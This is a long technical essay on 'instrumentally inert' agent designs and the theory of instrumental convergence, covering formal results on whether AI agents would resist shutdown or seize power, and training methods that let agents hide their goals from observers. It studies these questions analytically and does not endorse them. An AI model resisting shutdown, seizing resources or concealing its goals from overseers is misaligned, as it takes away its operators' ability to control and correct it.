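# Instrumentally inert agents: designs whose actions cannot be predicted without knowing the utility function

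## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

An instrumentally inert agent is a theoretical design for an artificial agent. Without knowing the agent's goal, nobody can predict its actions better than a probability distribution chosen in advance allows. The design responds to a long-standing worry in AI safety that capable agents with different goals would all do some of the same dangerous things, such as resisting shutdown or hoarding resources, because those things help with almost any goal. Philosophers still disagree about how strong this tendency is, and they frame the debate in terms from decision theory.

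### Means, ends and prediction

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An action has only an expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a sister with pneumonia, whose survival has utility 1 and whose death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she is given penicillin and 0.3 if she isn't, so these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug. An agent that maximises expected utility gives it to her.

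The patient's survival is a terminal goal, something the agent wants for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, which the agent values only for what it leads to. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would keep the drug away from her, even though its utility function had not changed.

Car keys are useful for a great many ends, unlike penicillin, which has a fairly narrow set of uses. A stranger can guess that someone leaving the house to drive will take the keys, without knowing whether the trip is for chocolate or for work. The idea of instrumental convergence applies the same guesswork to artificial agents.

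Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system needs nothing like a fear of death to protect itself. In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gave the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

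Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final (terminal) goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality alone would make an unfamiliar agent look unpredictable, but convergence means that an observer who knows virtually nothing about a machine's final goals may still be able to predict some of the instrumental goals it will pursue.

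The observer can make only coarse forecasts, though. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) compare this to playing against a very strong chess program, where a human can't tell where the program will move next but can be quite sure who will win. Bostrom likewise cautions that the instrumental goals are predictable but the particular actions are not. Anyone who hopes to remove the predictability therefore needs to consider the probability of a whole class of actions, because a machine might have ten thousand ways of avoiding shutdown, each of them improbable, and still be almost certain to avoid it.

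### Ignorance as a random draw

Several people have tried to make the phrase "a wide range of final goals" more precise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, where an agent uses resources to act in each region and may gain resources by doing so. Extra resources never hurt the agent, since it can leave them unused. So even an agent that is indifferent to a region, such as the one where humans live, has reason to strip it of resources if it gains more than it uses. This result depends on the model's separate regions and its rules for how resources grow.

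*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops most of that structure. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and each position in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent can still bring about from there. The agent picks the branch whose best lottery has the highest expected utility.

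Tarsney then represents ignorance of the agent's goals as a random draw of its utility function, and he assumes as little as he can about the distribution. The distribution must be symmetric, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as probable as the same assignment with the outcomes shuffled. An agent is therefore as likely to prefer paperclips to poems by some margin as to prefer poems to paperclips by the same margin. The distribution must also be regular, meaning that every region of non-zero volume in the space of utility functions has non-zero probability, so no sort of goal is ruled out in advance. Finally, it must be almost surely non-uniform, meaning that there is zero probability of drawing an agent that gives every outcome the same utility and so in effect has no goals.

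In his terminology, a random agent is an expected-utility maximiser with a utility function drawn from such a distribution. It breaks ties uniformly at random. Suppose it faces two branches, one of which ranks above the other on some scale, such as power. The scale is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to take the higher branch, and absolutely convergent if it takes the higher branch with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the conditions above.

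When one branch offers every lottery that the other offers and some more, its advantage is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Tarsney's Proposition 1). The larger branch is never worse, because the agent can achieve anything on it that it could have achieved on the smaller one. For some utility functions, one of the extra lotteries is better than everything on the smaller branch, and this stays true if the utility function changes slightly. Regularity guarantees that these cases have positive probability. In all other cases the branches tie and the agent flips a coin.

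A small example, not one of Tarsney's, quantifies this. The smaller branch offers a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, the larger branch offers a choice among outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and no two outcomes have equal utility. By symmetry, outcome 3 is the best with probability 1/3, and then the agent must take the larger branch. Otherwise both branches contain the best outcome, and the agent takes the larger one half the time. An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants should therefore assign probability 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3 to the agent taking the larger branch.

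Proposition 2 concerns a stronger advantage, where the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Any small change to a lottery on the smaller branch then gives a lottery available on the larger one. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others can therefore do slightly better than its favourite lottery on the smaller branch by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it takes the larger branch. It does so even at some risk of a bad outcome, provided the risk is small enough.

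These propositions cover several items on the older lists, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information cannot shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The case for resources is weaker, because they would have to help with every end the agent might have, which Tarsney admits is a stretch.

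He also admits that real choices are seldom like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Proposition 5 rules out a broader measure of power that ranks every pair of positions and still predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. On one branch, the agent can remove any one outcome and then face an even lottery over the other nine. On the other branch, it can triple the weight of any one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

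| Agent | Strike one outcome out | Triple one outcome's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one disaster, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of getting the one prize. Distributions that satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions can be arbitrarily close to a population consisting entirely of either type. The branch a random agent favours therefore depends on the population, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot predict it.

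The exception is an agent that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For nearly every utility function, such power is better than nearly every other position. Tarsney therefore argues that whether convergence predicts much about future AI systems depends on whether any of them will have a chance to gain such power, or whether they will exist among many rivals as people do now.

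### Biases, or a drive for power

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* begins by distinguishing the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which it says Bostrom's thesis conflates. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the odds of failure. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires a claim about what is rational for it to pursue.

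To test that claim, he too draws the agent's desires at random, but under somewhat different assumptions. Every possible world has the same expected degree of satisfaction, the distribution is symmetric around that value, and how well one world satisfies the agent gives no information about any other. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them looks very much like an attempt to acquire resources.

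The even odds in this result depend on the assumption of symmetry around the mean, which the easy-to-please population does not satisfy. Suppose each world satisfies the agent fully with probability 0.9 and not at all with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A quick calculation, again not Gallow's, shows that the agent prefers a guaranteed world to an even gamble between two others about 17% of the time and prefers the gamble about 10% of the time.

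A difference that probably matters more is that Gallow, unlike Tarsney, thinks the outcomes of real decisions record which act the agent chose, since an agent might care about that too. Dying and surviving but doing nothing are then different outcomes, and no branch literally contains the lotteries of another, so Propositions 1 and 2 remain true but never apply.

Gallow finds biases once there are more than two acts or more than one stage. When desires are normally distributed, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible consequences is an average over them, so it tends to be near the middle, while an act with one certain consequence is more often the best or the worst available. The bias is modest in his three-act example, where the probabilities of choosing each act are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

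The agent also tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose ten prizes are offered, one each day, and taking a prize ends the game. If nothing is known about the agent's tastes, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent has a nine in ten chance of waiting. Similarly, it often favours keeping its present desires, because they leave it free to pick whichever later option it now likes best.

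None of this amounts to a drive for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible later choices, so the bias favours it. He concludes that the convergence thesis has some truth in it but is mostly false.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds on this by arguing that the case for catastrophe requires a wide range of agents to be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence that power is useful is far from enough to establish this. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he cares about other things as well.

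Thorstad's main formal target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, and that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later generalised. It compares ways of reassigning rewards among the states of an environment and finds that at least as many favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. A shutdown state with no exit does badly in that count. Thorstad proposes replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, which the agent can wander through but never leave. The count then favours entering Dreamland. If a defender accepts this result, the danger has an easy remedy. If the defender replies that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, it is hard to see why counting states told anyone much about shutdown.

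Thorstad also objects more generally that an agent acts on the values it has, and that permutations of those values have no influence on it. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. The reverse preference is mathematically possible, but he was never likely to end up with it, and he thinks a competently trained AI system might be in the same position. (He calls this the "motivational inertness" of permuted values, which is unrelated to inert agents.) As partial support, he cites GPT-4o, which refused for the right moral reasons when asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up a cancer cure. That is thin evidence, because a good answer in conversation shows that a model understands the moral objection, but not what it would do if it had a goal and the means to pursue it. Still, Thorstad's complaint seems right, and Tarsney says he has given no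 argument for treating the goals of actual AI systems as anything like random.

This dispute determines how much convergence a design would have to suppress. Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or prevent them. If Proposition 2 applies, practically every utility function favours preventing them, and a designer who wants a different result on average has to override practically all of them. On Gallow's assumptions, in a one-off choice, the average probability that the agent prevents shutdown is already one half, so there is no convergence to remove. That probability is still alarming, so the absence of convergence doesn't prove that the agent is safe. If Thorstad is right about training, an average over random goals may describe agents that nobody will build.

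A designer who writes down the probabilities of the goals an agent might receive can, at least in principle, work out how predictable its actions are under those probabilities, regardless of what holds for agents in general. The engineering question is then whether anyone could build an agent whose actions cannot be predicted without knowing its goal.

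## Stating the condition, and telling it apart from independence

Donald Hobson proposed an agent of this kind in October 2022, in a short post on the forum LessWrong titled *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless*. He introduced it as "yet another unworkable agent design that uses infinite compute", but his post replaces the loose idea of an agent without instrumental goals with a condition exact enough to check.

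Hobson defines an AI as pursuing an instrumental value if someone with no idea of its utility function can still predict that it will probably take some action X. He wants an AI that pursues no instrumental values, so that anyone clueless about its utility function is equally clueless about its actions. He expects such an agent to be safe because a utility function picked at random would produce a safely random output. That argument needs checking separately.

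This definition is narrower than the usual one. A doctor who gives penicillin for pneumonia is using a means to an end, but by Hobson's definition she isn't pursuing an instrumental value, because a stranger who didn't know her aims wouldn't have predicted the treatment. Taking the car keys does count, because so many errands need a car. Hobson has therefore defined an agent that can use any means to its end except those outsiders would have expected, although he writes that his AI ignores all instrumental values.

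Hobson's definition is broader in another respect, because it also counts widely shared terminal goals as instrumental values. If nearly every utility function the agent might have places some value on music for its own sake, an observer can predict that the agent will play music, and the definition therefore counts this as an instrumental value. A designer who suppresses predictable actions will thus suppress the pursuit of widely shared terminal goals as well as widely shared means.

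### The fixed-average condition

The design needs a set of observations O, a set of actions A and a set of utility functions U. The designer also chooses a prior P, which gives each utility function u in U a probability P(u), and a reference distribution Q, which gives each action a in A a probability Q(a). The agent is a policy f, where f(a | o, u) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o and has utility function u.

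A commenter on the post offered a terser version in which f maps each utility function to a distribution over actions, g is a distribution over utility functions, h is a distribution over actions, and f and g must combine into h. Here g is the prior and h is the reference distribution. The equation below is a reconstruction from Hobson's description and the commenter's, so the notation is not theirs. For every observation o and every action a:

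Σ_u P(u) f(a | o, u) = Q(a)

The left side is the average policy. For an action a, it is the sum over all utility functions of the probability of a under each one, multiplied by that utility function's prior probability. (If there are infinitely many utility functions, as in any realistic case, an integral may have to replace the sum.) The fixed-average condition is that this average must equal Q(a).

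Suppose an agent's goal is either paperclips or staples, each with prior probability 1/2, and that preventing a shutdown would serve either goal. The designer sets the probability of prevention in Q to 0.01. An ordinary maximiser prevents the shutdown under either goal, so its average probability of prevention is 1 and it fails the condition. An agent that meets the condition could prevent the shutdown with probability 0.01 under both goals, or with probability 0.02 if its goal is paperclips and never if its goal is staples. If the prior were 0.2 on paperclips and 0.8 on staples, the probability under paperclips could be as high as 0.05, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

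So what the agent may do with one goal depends on what it would have done with the others. The agent needs so much computation because, before it acts, it has to settle how it would behave under every utility function in U, including those it doesn't have.

The condition applies to each observation separately. Whatever its goal, an agent could always allow shutdown by day, when its operators are watching, and always prevent it at night. If half of its observations come at night, it prevents shutdown half the time overall, so a designer who compared only the overall rate with a Q of 50/50 would be satisfied. But an observer who knows that it is night can predict the agent perfectly. The condition excludes this agent because its average policy at night puts probability 1 on prevention.

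Since the equation must hold for each action, it also holds for any set of actions. Summing it over a harmful set B shows that the average probability of taking an action in B is exactly Q(B), the total probability that the reference distribution assigns to B. Ten thousand improbable ways of avoiding shutdown can therefore no longer add up to near certainty, unless the designer has chosen a Q in which they do.

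A scoring rule can also make exact the claim that nobody can predict the agent better than Q allows. Suppose an observer announces a probability r(a) for each action and scores log2 r(a), where a is the action the agent takes. Scores are never positive, and higher is better. If the observer's beliefs about the goal match P, the expected score is Σ_a Q(a) log2 r(a), which is highest when r equals Q. With two actions and a uniform Q, a 50/50 forecast scores −1 on average. A 90/10 forecast averages about −1.74, because it favors the wrong action half the time, and a confident miss lowers the score more than a confident hit raises it.

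The condition rules out only predictions beyond those the designer has written into Q. If Q gives a probability of 0.99 to sitting still, an observer who knows nothing about the goal can be 99% sure that the agent will sit still, so "clueless about its actions" is too strong a description.

Whether the agent is unpredictable depends on the observer's beliefs about its goal. Tarsney's results cover a broad class of distributions, but Hobson's agent is built around a single distribution, P, and becomes predictable to anyone who has reason to use a different one. For example, an agent might make paperclips if its goal is paperclips and staples if its goal is staples, with a prior of 1/2 on each goal. An observer who has heard that the owner runs a paperclip factory, and so puts 90% on the paperclip goal, will predict paperclips with 90% confidence and usually be right.

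*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises a more general problem with such priors. According to the paper, the designer builds the prior into the agent in much of the earlier work. Evaluating the agent relative to that prior then makes little sense, because the prior is part of what needs evaluating. The paper's own analysis uses a prior that represents the uncertainty of the designer or a third party, not the agent's.

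In Hobson's design, the agent needs P to work out which policies meet the condition, and the designers need P to state what the condition achieves. The guarantee relative to P is therefore true by construction. It is informative about an actual agent only if P is a sensible description of what some outsider doesn't know, which requires a separate argument. P can hardly describe the designers' own ignorance, since they know which utility function they gave the agent.

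### Three agents with two goals

Hobson's principle is different from independence, which requires the agent's actions to be uninformative about its utility function. A quick summary of the proposal could confuse the two, since both concern someone who doesn't know the goal. Under independence, the agent must act the same way for a given observation, whatever its utility function. In symbols, f(a | o, u) = f(a | o, u′) for any two utility functions u and u′ with positive prior probability.

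The fixed-average condition limits how well an observer can predict actions without knowing the goal, while independence prevents an observer from working out the goal by watching the actions. A simple setting, which Hobson uses for another purpose, is enough to show the difference. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and its goal is either paperclips or staples. Let both goals have prior probability 1/2, and let Q give each output probability 1/2. The three example agents below do not come from the post.

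| Agent | Chance of 0 if the goal is paperclips | Chance of 0 if the goal is staples | Average chance of 0 | Fixed-average condition | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Holds |
| Specialised | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Holds | Fails |
| Coin-tossing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Holds | Holds |

The convergent agent outputs 0 whichever goal it has. If 0 stands for "seize the factory", this is complete instrumental convergence, and anyone can predict the action without knowing the goal. Yet the agent fully satisfies independence, because its output gives no information about its goal. An observer who thought paperclips and staples equally likely before seeing the output will still think so afterwards, since both goals lead to the same output.

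Nobody can predict the specialised agent's output without knowing its goal, so it meets Hobson's requirement. Its output also fully reveals its goal, since 0 means paperclips and 1 means staples. Anyone who knows the goal, such as the owner who chose it, can predict the output with certainty, so an agent can be inert and still be fully predictable to its owner.

The coin-tossing agent meets both requirements by ignoring its utility function, and any agent that meets both must do the same. Independence means that the agent has the same action probabilities under every utility function, so averaging over utility functions leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the average must also equal Q, the agent has to sample its actions from Q regardless of its utility function.

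An agent can also fail both requirements, for example by always outputting 0 when its goal is paperclips and tossing a coin when its goal is staples. The average chance of a 0 is then 3/4, which is too high, and a 0 is evidence that the goal is paperclips. So neither requirement implies or excludes the other.

It helps to write out the joint probabilities of goals and outputs. For the specialised agent they are as follows.

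| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is paperclips | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Goal is staples | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The row totals are the prior P and the column totals are the average policy. The fixed-average condition sets the column totals, but the four cells in the middle can take any probabilities that add up to the row and column totals. Independence requires each cell to equal its row total times its column total. Here that would mean 1/4 in every cell, as with the coin-tossing agent.

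The grid also shows that the fixed-average condition doesn't by itself make the agent serve its goal. Swapping the two rows of cells, so that the agent outputs 1 when its goal is paperclips and 0 when its goal is staples, leaves the totals unchanged, so the condition still holds. But if 0 was the output that led to paperclips, the agent now reliably serves the wrong goal. The condition uses utilities only as labels and doesn't depend on how good an action is. Hobson therefore adds a second step, in which the agent maximises expected utility among the policies that meet the condition.

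### Measuring what an action reveals

Between full disclosure and none there are many degrees, and information theory has a standard measure for them. The entropy of the agent's action, written H(A), is the uncertainty about it of an observer who doesn't know the goal. It equals −Σ p(a) log2 p(a), where p(a) is the average policy's probability for action a, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(A|U) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer learns the utility function. The mutual information is the difference between them:

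I(A;U) = H(A) − H(A|U)

The definition and everything else here assume a fixed observation. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;U) also equals H(U) − H(U|A), the amount by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the goal. It is zero exactly when A and U are independent.

For the convergent agent, H(A) and H(A|U) are both 0, so the mutual information is 0. For the coin-tossing agent, both are 1 bit, so the mutual information is also 0. For the specialised agent, H(A) is 1 bit and H(A|U) is 0, so the output reveals 1 bit, which is enough to identify which of the two equally likely goals the agent has. An agent that outputs 0 three quarters of the time for paperclips and one quarter of the time for staples still meets the fixed-average condition, and its output reveals about 0.19 bits.

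The exact relation between entropy and instrumental convergence seems to be unsettled. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that instrumental convergence exists when actions have different probabilities of being optimal for a randomly drawn reward function (which serves as the utility function). It leaves open whether the degree of convergence is formally related to the entropy of the distribution over sets of optimal policies. The two-goal examples suggest some relationship, because the convergent agent's average policy has zero entropy and the other two agents' average policies have the maximum. But entropy alone can't distinguish an agent that resists shutdown under every goal from one that accepts it under every goal. A designer who cares about the difference has to fix the probabilities of the actions, as Hobson does, and not only how spread out those probabilities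 are.

When the fixed-average condition holds, the average policy is Q, so H(A) equals H(Q), the entropy of the reference distribution, and the mutual information is H(Q) − H(A|U). A deterministic agent always takes the same action given the same observation and goal, so H(A|U) is 0 and its action reveals H(Q) bits about its goal. This is the most that any agent meeting Hobson's condition for the same Q can reveal.

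An agent's actions needn't reveal its whole utility function. Suppose there are eight equally likely utility functions, two possible outputs and a uniform Q. A deterministic agent could output 0 for four of the utility functions and 1 for the other four. Its output then reveals 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the utility function, which leaves four candidates.

A deterministic agent doesn't always exist, either. With two equally likely goals, a deterministic agent's average chance of outputting 0 can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it can't match a Q that gives 0 a probability of 0.9. The most informative agent that matches this Q always outputs 0 for one goal and outputs 0 with probability 0.8 for the other. Its output reveals about 0.11 bits about the goal. A more lopsided Q limits how much the goal can influence the agent's behaviour, and so how much the behaviour can reveal about the goal.

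Those two effects are really the same, which is the main reason not to treat disclosure as a flaw in the design. Mutual information can also be written as an average over goals:

I(A;U) = Σ_u P(u) Σ_a f(a | o, u) log2 [f(a | o, u) / Q(a)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between what the agent does with goal u and what Q prescribes. An action reveals the goal exactly to the extent that the goal moved the agent away from Q. If actions revealed nothing about the goal, the utility function would have no influence on what the agent does.

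### Agents that hide their goals

Independence is a reasonable aim for other purposes, such as keeping a secret, and researchers have designed training methods around it. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) describes an agent that maximises its expected reward plus β times the mutual information between its goal and its action, given its current state. The agent learns to signal its intentions if β is positive and to hide them if β is negative. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) addresses a related threat, in which an adversary can't see the agent's state and tries to infer part of it from the agent's actions. Its method also limits what the actions reveal.

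*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions* (2018) uses the same average policy as Hobson's method. It averages the agent's action probabilities over its possible goals to get a goal-independent policy, which it describes as the agent's "habit" when the goal is unknown. An agent that hides its intentions stays close to this habit whatever its goal, but the habit can be anything that brings in reward. Hobson instead fixes the habit in advance and lets the agent depart from it in whatever way suits its goal, provided that the departures cancel out across goals.

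The choice between these can determine whether convergence disappears or gets worse. In another invented example, the agent has three actions and two equally likely goals.

| Goal | Stockpile wire | Make paperclips | Make staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Staples | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary maximiser makes paperclips or staples, whichever it values, and never stockpiles wire, so there is no convergence on resources in this example. A heavy enough penalty for revealing its goal forces the agent to act the same way under both goals. Averaged over the two goals, making paperclips yields 0.5, making staples yields 0.5, and stockpiling wire yields 0.8, so the agent stockpiles wire whatever its goal. The penalty has created an instrumentally convergent action where there was none, because an agent that must hide its goal does best with an action that is fairly good for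 every goal.

Suppose the designer uses the fixed-average condition instead, with a Q that gives stockpiling a probability of 0.02 and each of the other actions 0.49. Under either goal, the agent does best by making its favoured product with probability 0.98 and stockpiling with probability 0.02, for an expected utility of 0.996. Stockpiling stays as rare as the designer wanted. Anyone who sees the agent make paperclips knows its goal, but that does no harm as far as convergence is concerned.

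"Uninformative about its utility function" is therefore a poor description of Hobson's proposal. It describes the convergent agent he is trying to avoid, but not the specialised agent that meets his condition. From here on, an instrumentally inert agent is one that meets the fixed-average condition, however much its actions reveal about its utility function. How good the condition is depends on P and Q, and Hobson's post lets the designer choose both almost freely.

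## Choosing the prior over goals and the reference distribution over actions

The fixed-average condition guarantees nothing until the designer chooses P and Q, and Hobson gives little guidance on either in *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless*. For P he suggests a distribution "such as uniform or complexity weighted", and for Q any probability distribution over the actions. Under natural assumptions, a designer who makes both uniform gets an ordinary maximiser, even though uniform distributions sound neutral.

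### What a uniform prior is uniform over

A uniform distribution needs a finite range, which may be why Hobson writes "(bounded?)" next to his utilities. Even if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the designer draws one independently for each outcome, the designer still has to decide what counts as an outcome, and that decision determines how much convergence there is to remove.

An imaginary machine has a screen and two buttons. It first either lets its operators disconnect it or stays connected, and then presses one of the buttons, twice. While it is connected, one button displays a circle and the other a square. Once it is disconnected, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays blank. Every outcome is equally likely to get the highest number, so the chance that staying connected is best equals the share of outcomes that require it.

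| What the utility function scores | Outcomes if disconnected | Outcomes if connected | Chance that staying connected is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten presses instead of two, the chance in the middle row rises to 1024/1025 and the other two stay the same. So a designer who draws utilities for whole histories, including the machine's own actions, finds no convergence on average. That isn't very reassuring, because many of these utility functions assign high value to pressing dead buttons in a particular order.

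People disagree about whether such a utility function is a goal at all. Coherence arguments say that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose out by its own standards. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Rohin Shah about whether these arguments give any reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

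The sceptical case rests on the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. For example, a robot whose motors twitch at random perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history, but nobody would say the robot has a goal. Maximising such a function therefore doesn't show that an agent has a goal.

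One reply is that the tailor-made utility function is extremely long. A record of a million random twitches has no short description, so nobody would specify it as a goal. People specify goals that add up a score over time or grade an end state, and with these goals the same few means, such as staying switched on, are useful in a great many situations. This reply is stronger than the claim that a robot that valued twitching would guard against breaking down so that it could go on twitching. That claim holds for a robot designed to twitch as many times as possible, but not for one whose motors are driven by random numbers.

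This is an argument for weighting by complexity, which gives a utility function the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A goal that takes 50 bits to write down then gets 2^950 times the weight of a table of twitches that takes 1,000 bits. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the formula for AIXI, an idealised agent that weights possible environments in much the same way.

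However, complexity weighting doesn't get rid of noise. A few lines of code can assign a pseudorandom score to every history, and this utility function is short but no more goal-like than the table. So on either of Hobson's suggestions, P assigns some probability to utility functions that no designer would install. The weights also depend on the programming language. If "paperclip" takes 20 more bits to express in one language than in another, the paperclip goal's weight is about a million times smaller in the first language.

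### Noise in the prior

For example, suppose 99% of P falls on noise that is indifferent to seizing power, and 1% on goals that all favour it. The designer sets Q(seize) at 1%, expecting seizures to be rare. But the agent can then seize power with certainty under every one of those goals and never under the noise, and still match Q on average, because 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Hobson's maximisation step leads to this policy because never seizing power under the noise sacrifices no utility there and allows higher utility under every goal. If the agent had even a 0.1% probability of seizing power under the noise, it could have only a 90.1% probability of doing so under the goals, and no utility function would be better served.

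An observer who believes P expects a seizure 1% of the time, while one who knows only that the agent has a real goal is certain of a seizure. That is about the least anyone could know about a machine someone chose to build, so for any realistic outsider this agent has an instrumental value in exactly Hobson's sense.

Real noise would seldom be exactly indifferent between seizing power and refraining, but it would be close. Suppose that each option makes a different set of 1,000 histories available, that the agent can bring about any of them, and that utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best history on each side is then worth about 0.999, and the typical gap between the two is about 0.001. A goal that gains 0.5 from seizing power has a gap 500 times as large. If the designer scores policies by their average expected utility over P, goals like this will therefore get nearly all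 the seizures that Q allows.

In general, the probability of the harmful set B, averaged over any group G of utility functions, can be as high as Q(B)/P(G), capped at 1. With Q(seize) at 1%, the highest possible average for real goals depends on their share of the prior as follows.

| Share of P that falls on goals | Highest average chance of a seizure among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
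| 10% | 10% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

A designer could lower Q(seize) to 0.01%, which brings the ceiling in the worked case back down to 1%. This works when the share of goals is known and not too small. But under a uniform draw over long histories, anything recognisable as a goal may be so rare that no usable Q(seize) is low enough.

Removing the noise from U would be cleaner, but it requires a test for what counts as a goal, and the twitching robot passes the obvious test.

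The designer could also impose the condition on each class separately, so that the average over goals equals Q and so does the average over noise. An observer who knows that the agent has a real goal then gains nothing from that knowledge. But other observers may know that the goal concerns manufacturing, or even office supplies. Each finer division protects against a better-informed observer and leaves the agent less room to serve its goal. Once every class contains a single utility function, the agent must sample its actions from Q regardless of its goal, like the coin-tossing agent. The most sensible choice is probably a P that describes what a reasonably well-informed stranger would believe about the machine, which means a P concentrated on the kinds of goals people actually install.

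### From motor torques to errands

Hobson illustrates the choice of Q with a robot. Suppose it has ten motors, each of which can push forward, push back or rest, and the settings change twenty times a second. If an action is one second of motor commands, there are 3^200 actions, or roughly 10^95. Even if 10^24 of them were steps forward, a uniform Q would give stepping forward a probability below 10^−71. The robot's policy, averaged over its possible goals, has to match Q, so on average the robot thrashes on the floor.

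Walking is useful for nearly any goal the robot might have, so it is the kind of action the condition suppresses. If Q is a distribution over raw motor commands, the condition treats walking like seizing power, which is also useful for nearly any goal, because both are extremely improbable when the motors turn at random.

Hobson concedes that it isn't easy to whitelist a few instrumental actions that the designer doesn't mind, but says "you can fake it" by having the AI's output call simple hardcoded functions for walking and picking up objects instead of driving the motors directly. With a random utility function, the robot then walks to random places and picks up random objects.

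Suppose there are 20 places and 10 objects, and each action is a command to take one object to one place. A uniform Q gives each of the 200 commands a probability of 1/200. Anyone can predict that the robot will walk, but the condition allows this because every action on the list involves walking. The programmer has approved the walking in advance, and the utility function affects only which errand the robot runs. If a goal has a prior probability of 1/200 or less, an agent with that goal can always run the errand that serves it best, provided that the agent runs that errand rarely enough under other goals to keep its overall probability at 1/200.

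A person can read through 200 commands and strike out the bad ones, which nobody could do with 10^95 motor sequences. But they can't tell from the list what a command will do in a particular situation. A random object might be a cushion or a kitchen knife, and carrying something across a corridor is safer than carrying it across a motorway. Hobson uses the same Q for every observation. A designer could let Q vary with what the robot sees, but would then need to justify a separate distribution for each observation.

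The same problem is worse for text. A uniform Q over 100-character messages, drawn from the 95 printable keyboard characters, gives any particular message a probability of about 10^−198. A message sampled from Q is almost certainly gibberish, which makes it safe but useless. Random code is probably similar, since most random strings won't compile. In a language where every string is a valid program, most programs would presumably crash or do nothing interesting, but it is hard to be sure because reading a program doesn't always reveal what it does.

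A designer who wants readable output might take Q from a model of human writing. This Q would include scams, threats and appeals for money at roughly the rate people write them. It would also reflect human instrumental convergence, since people with very different aims all look after their health and finances. Because the condition is an equality, the agent must do these things at the human rate on average over P.

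### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar difficulty with quantilizers, which sample from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. They use the analogy of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple, without having to be sure that any particular apple is good.

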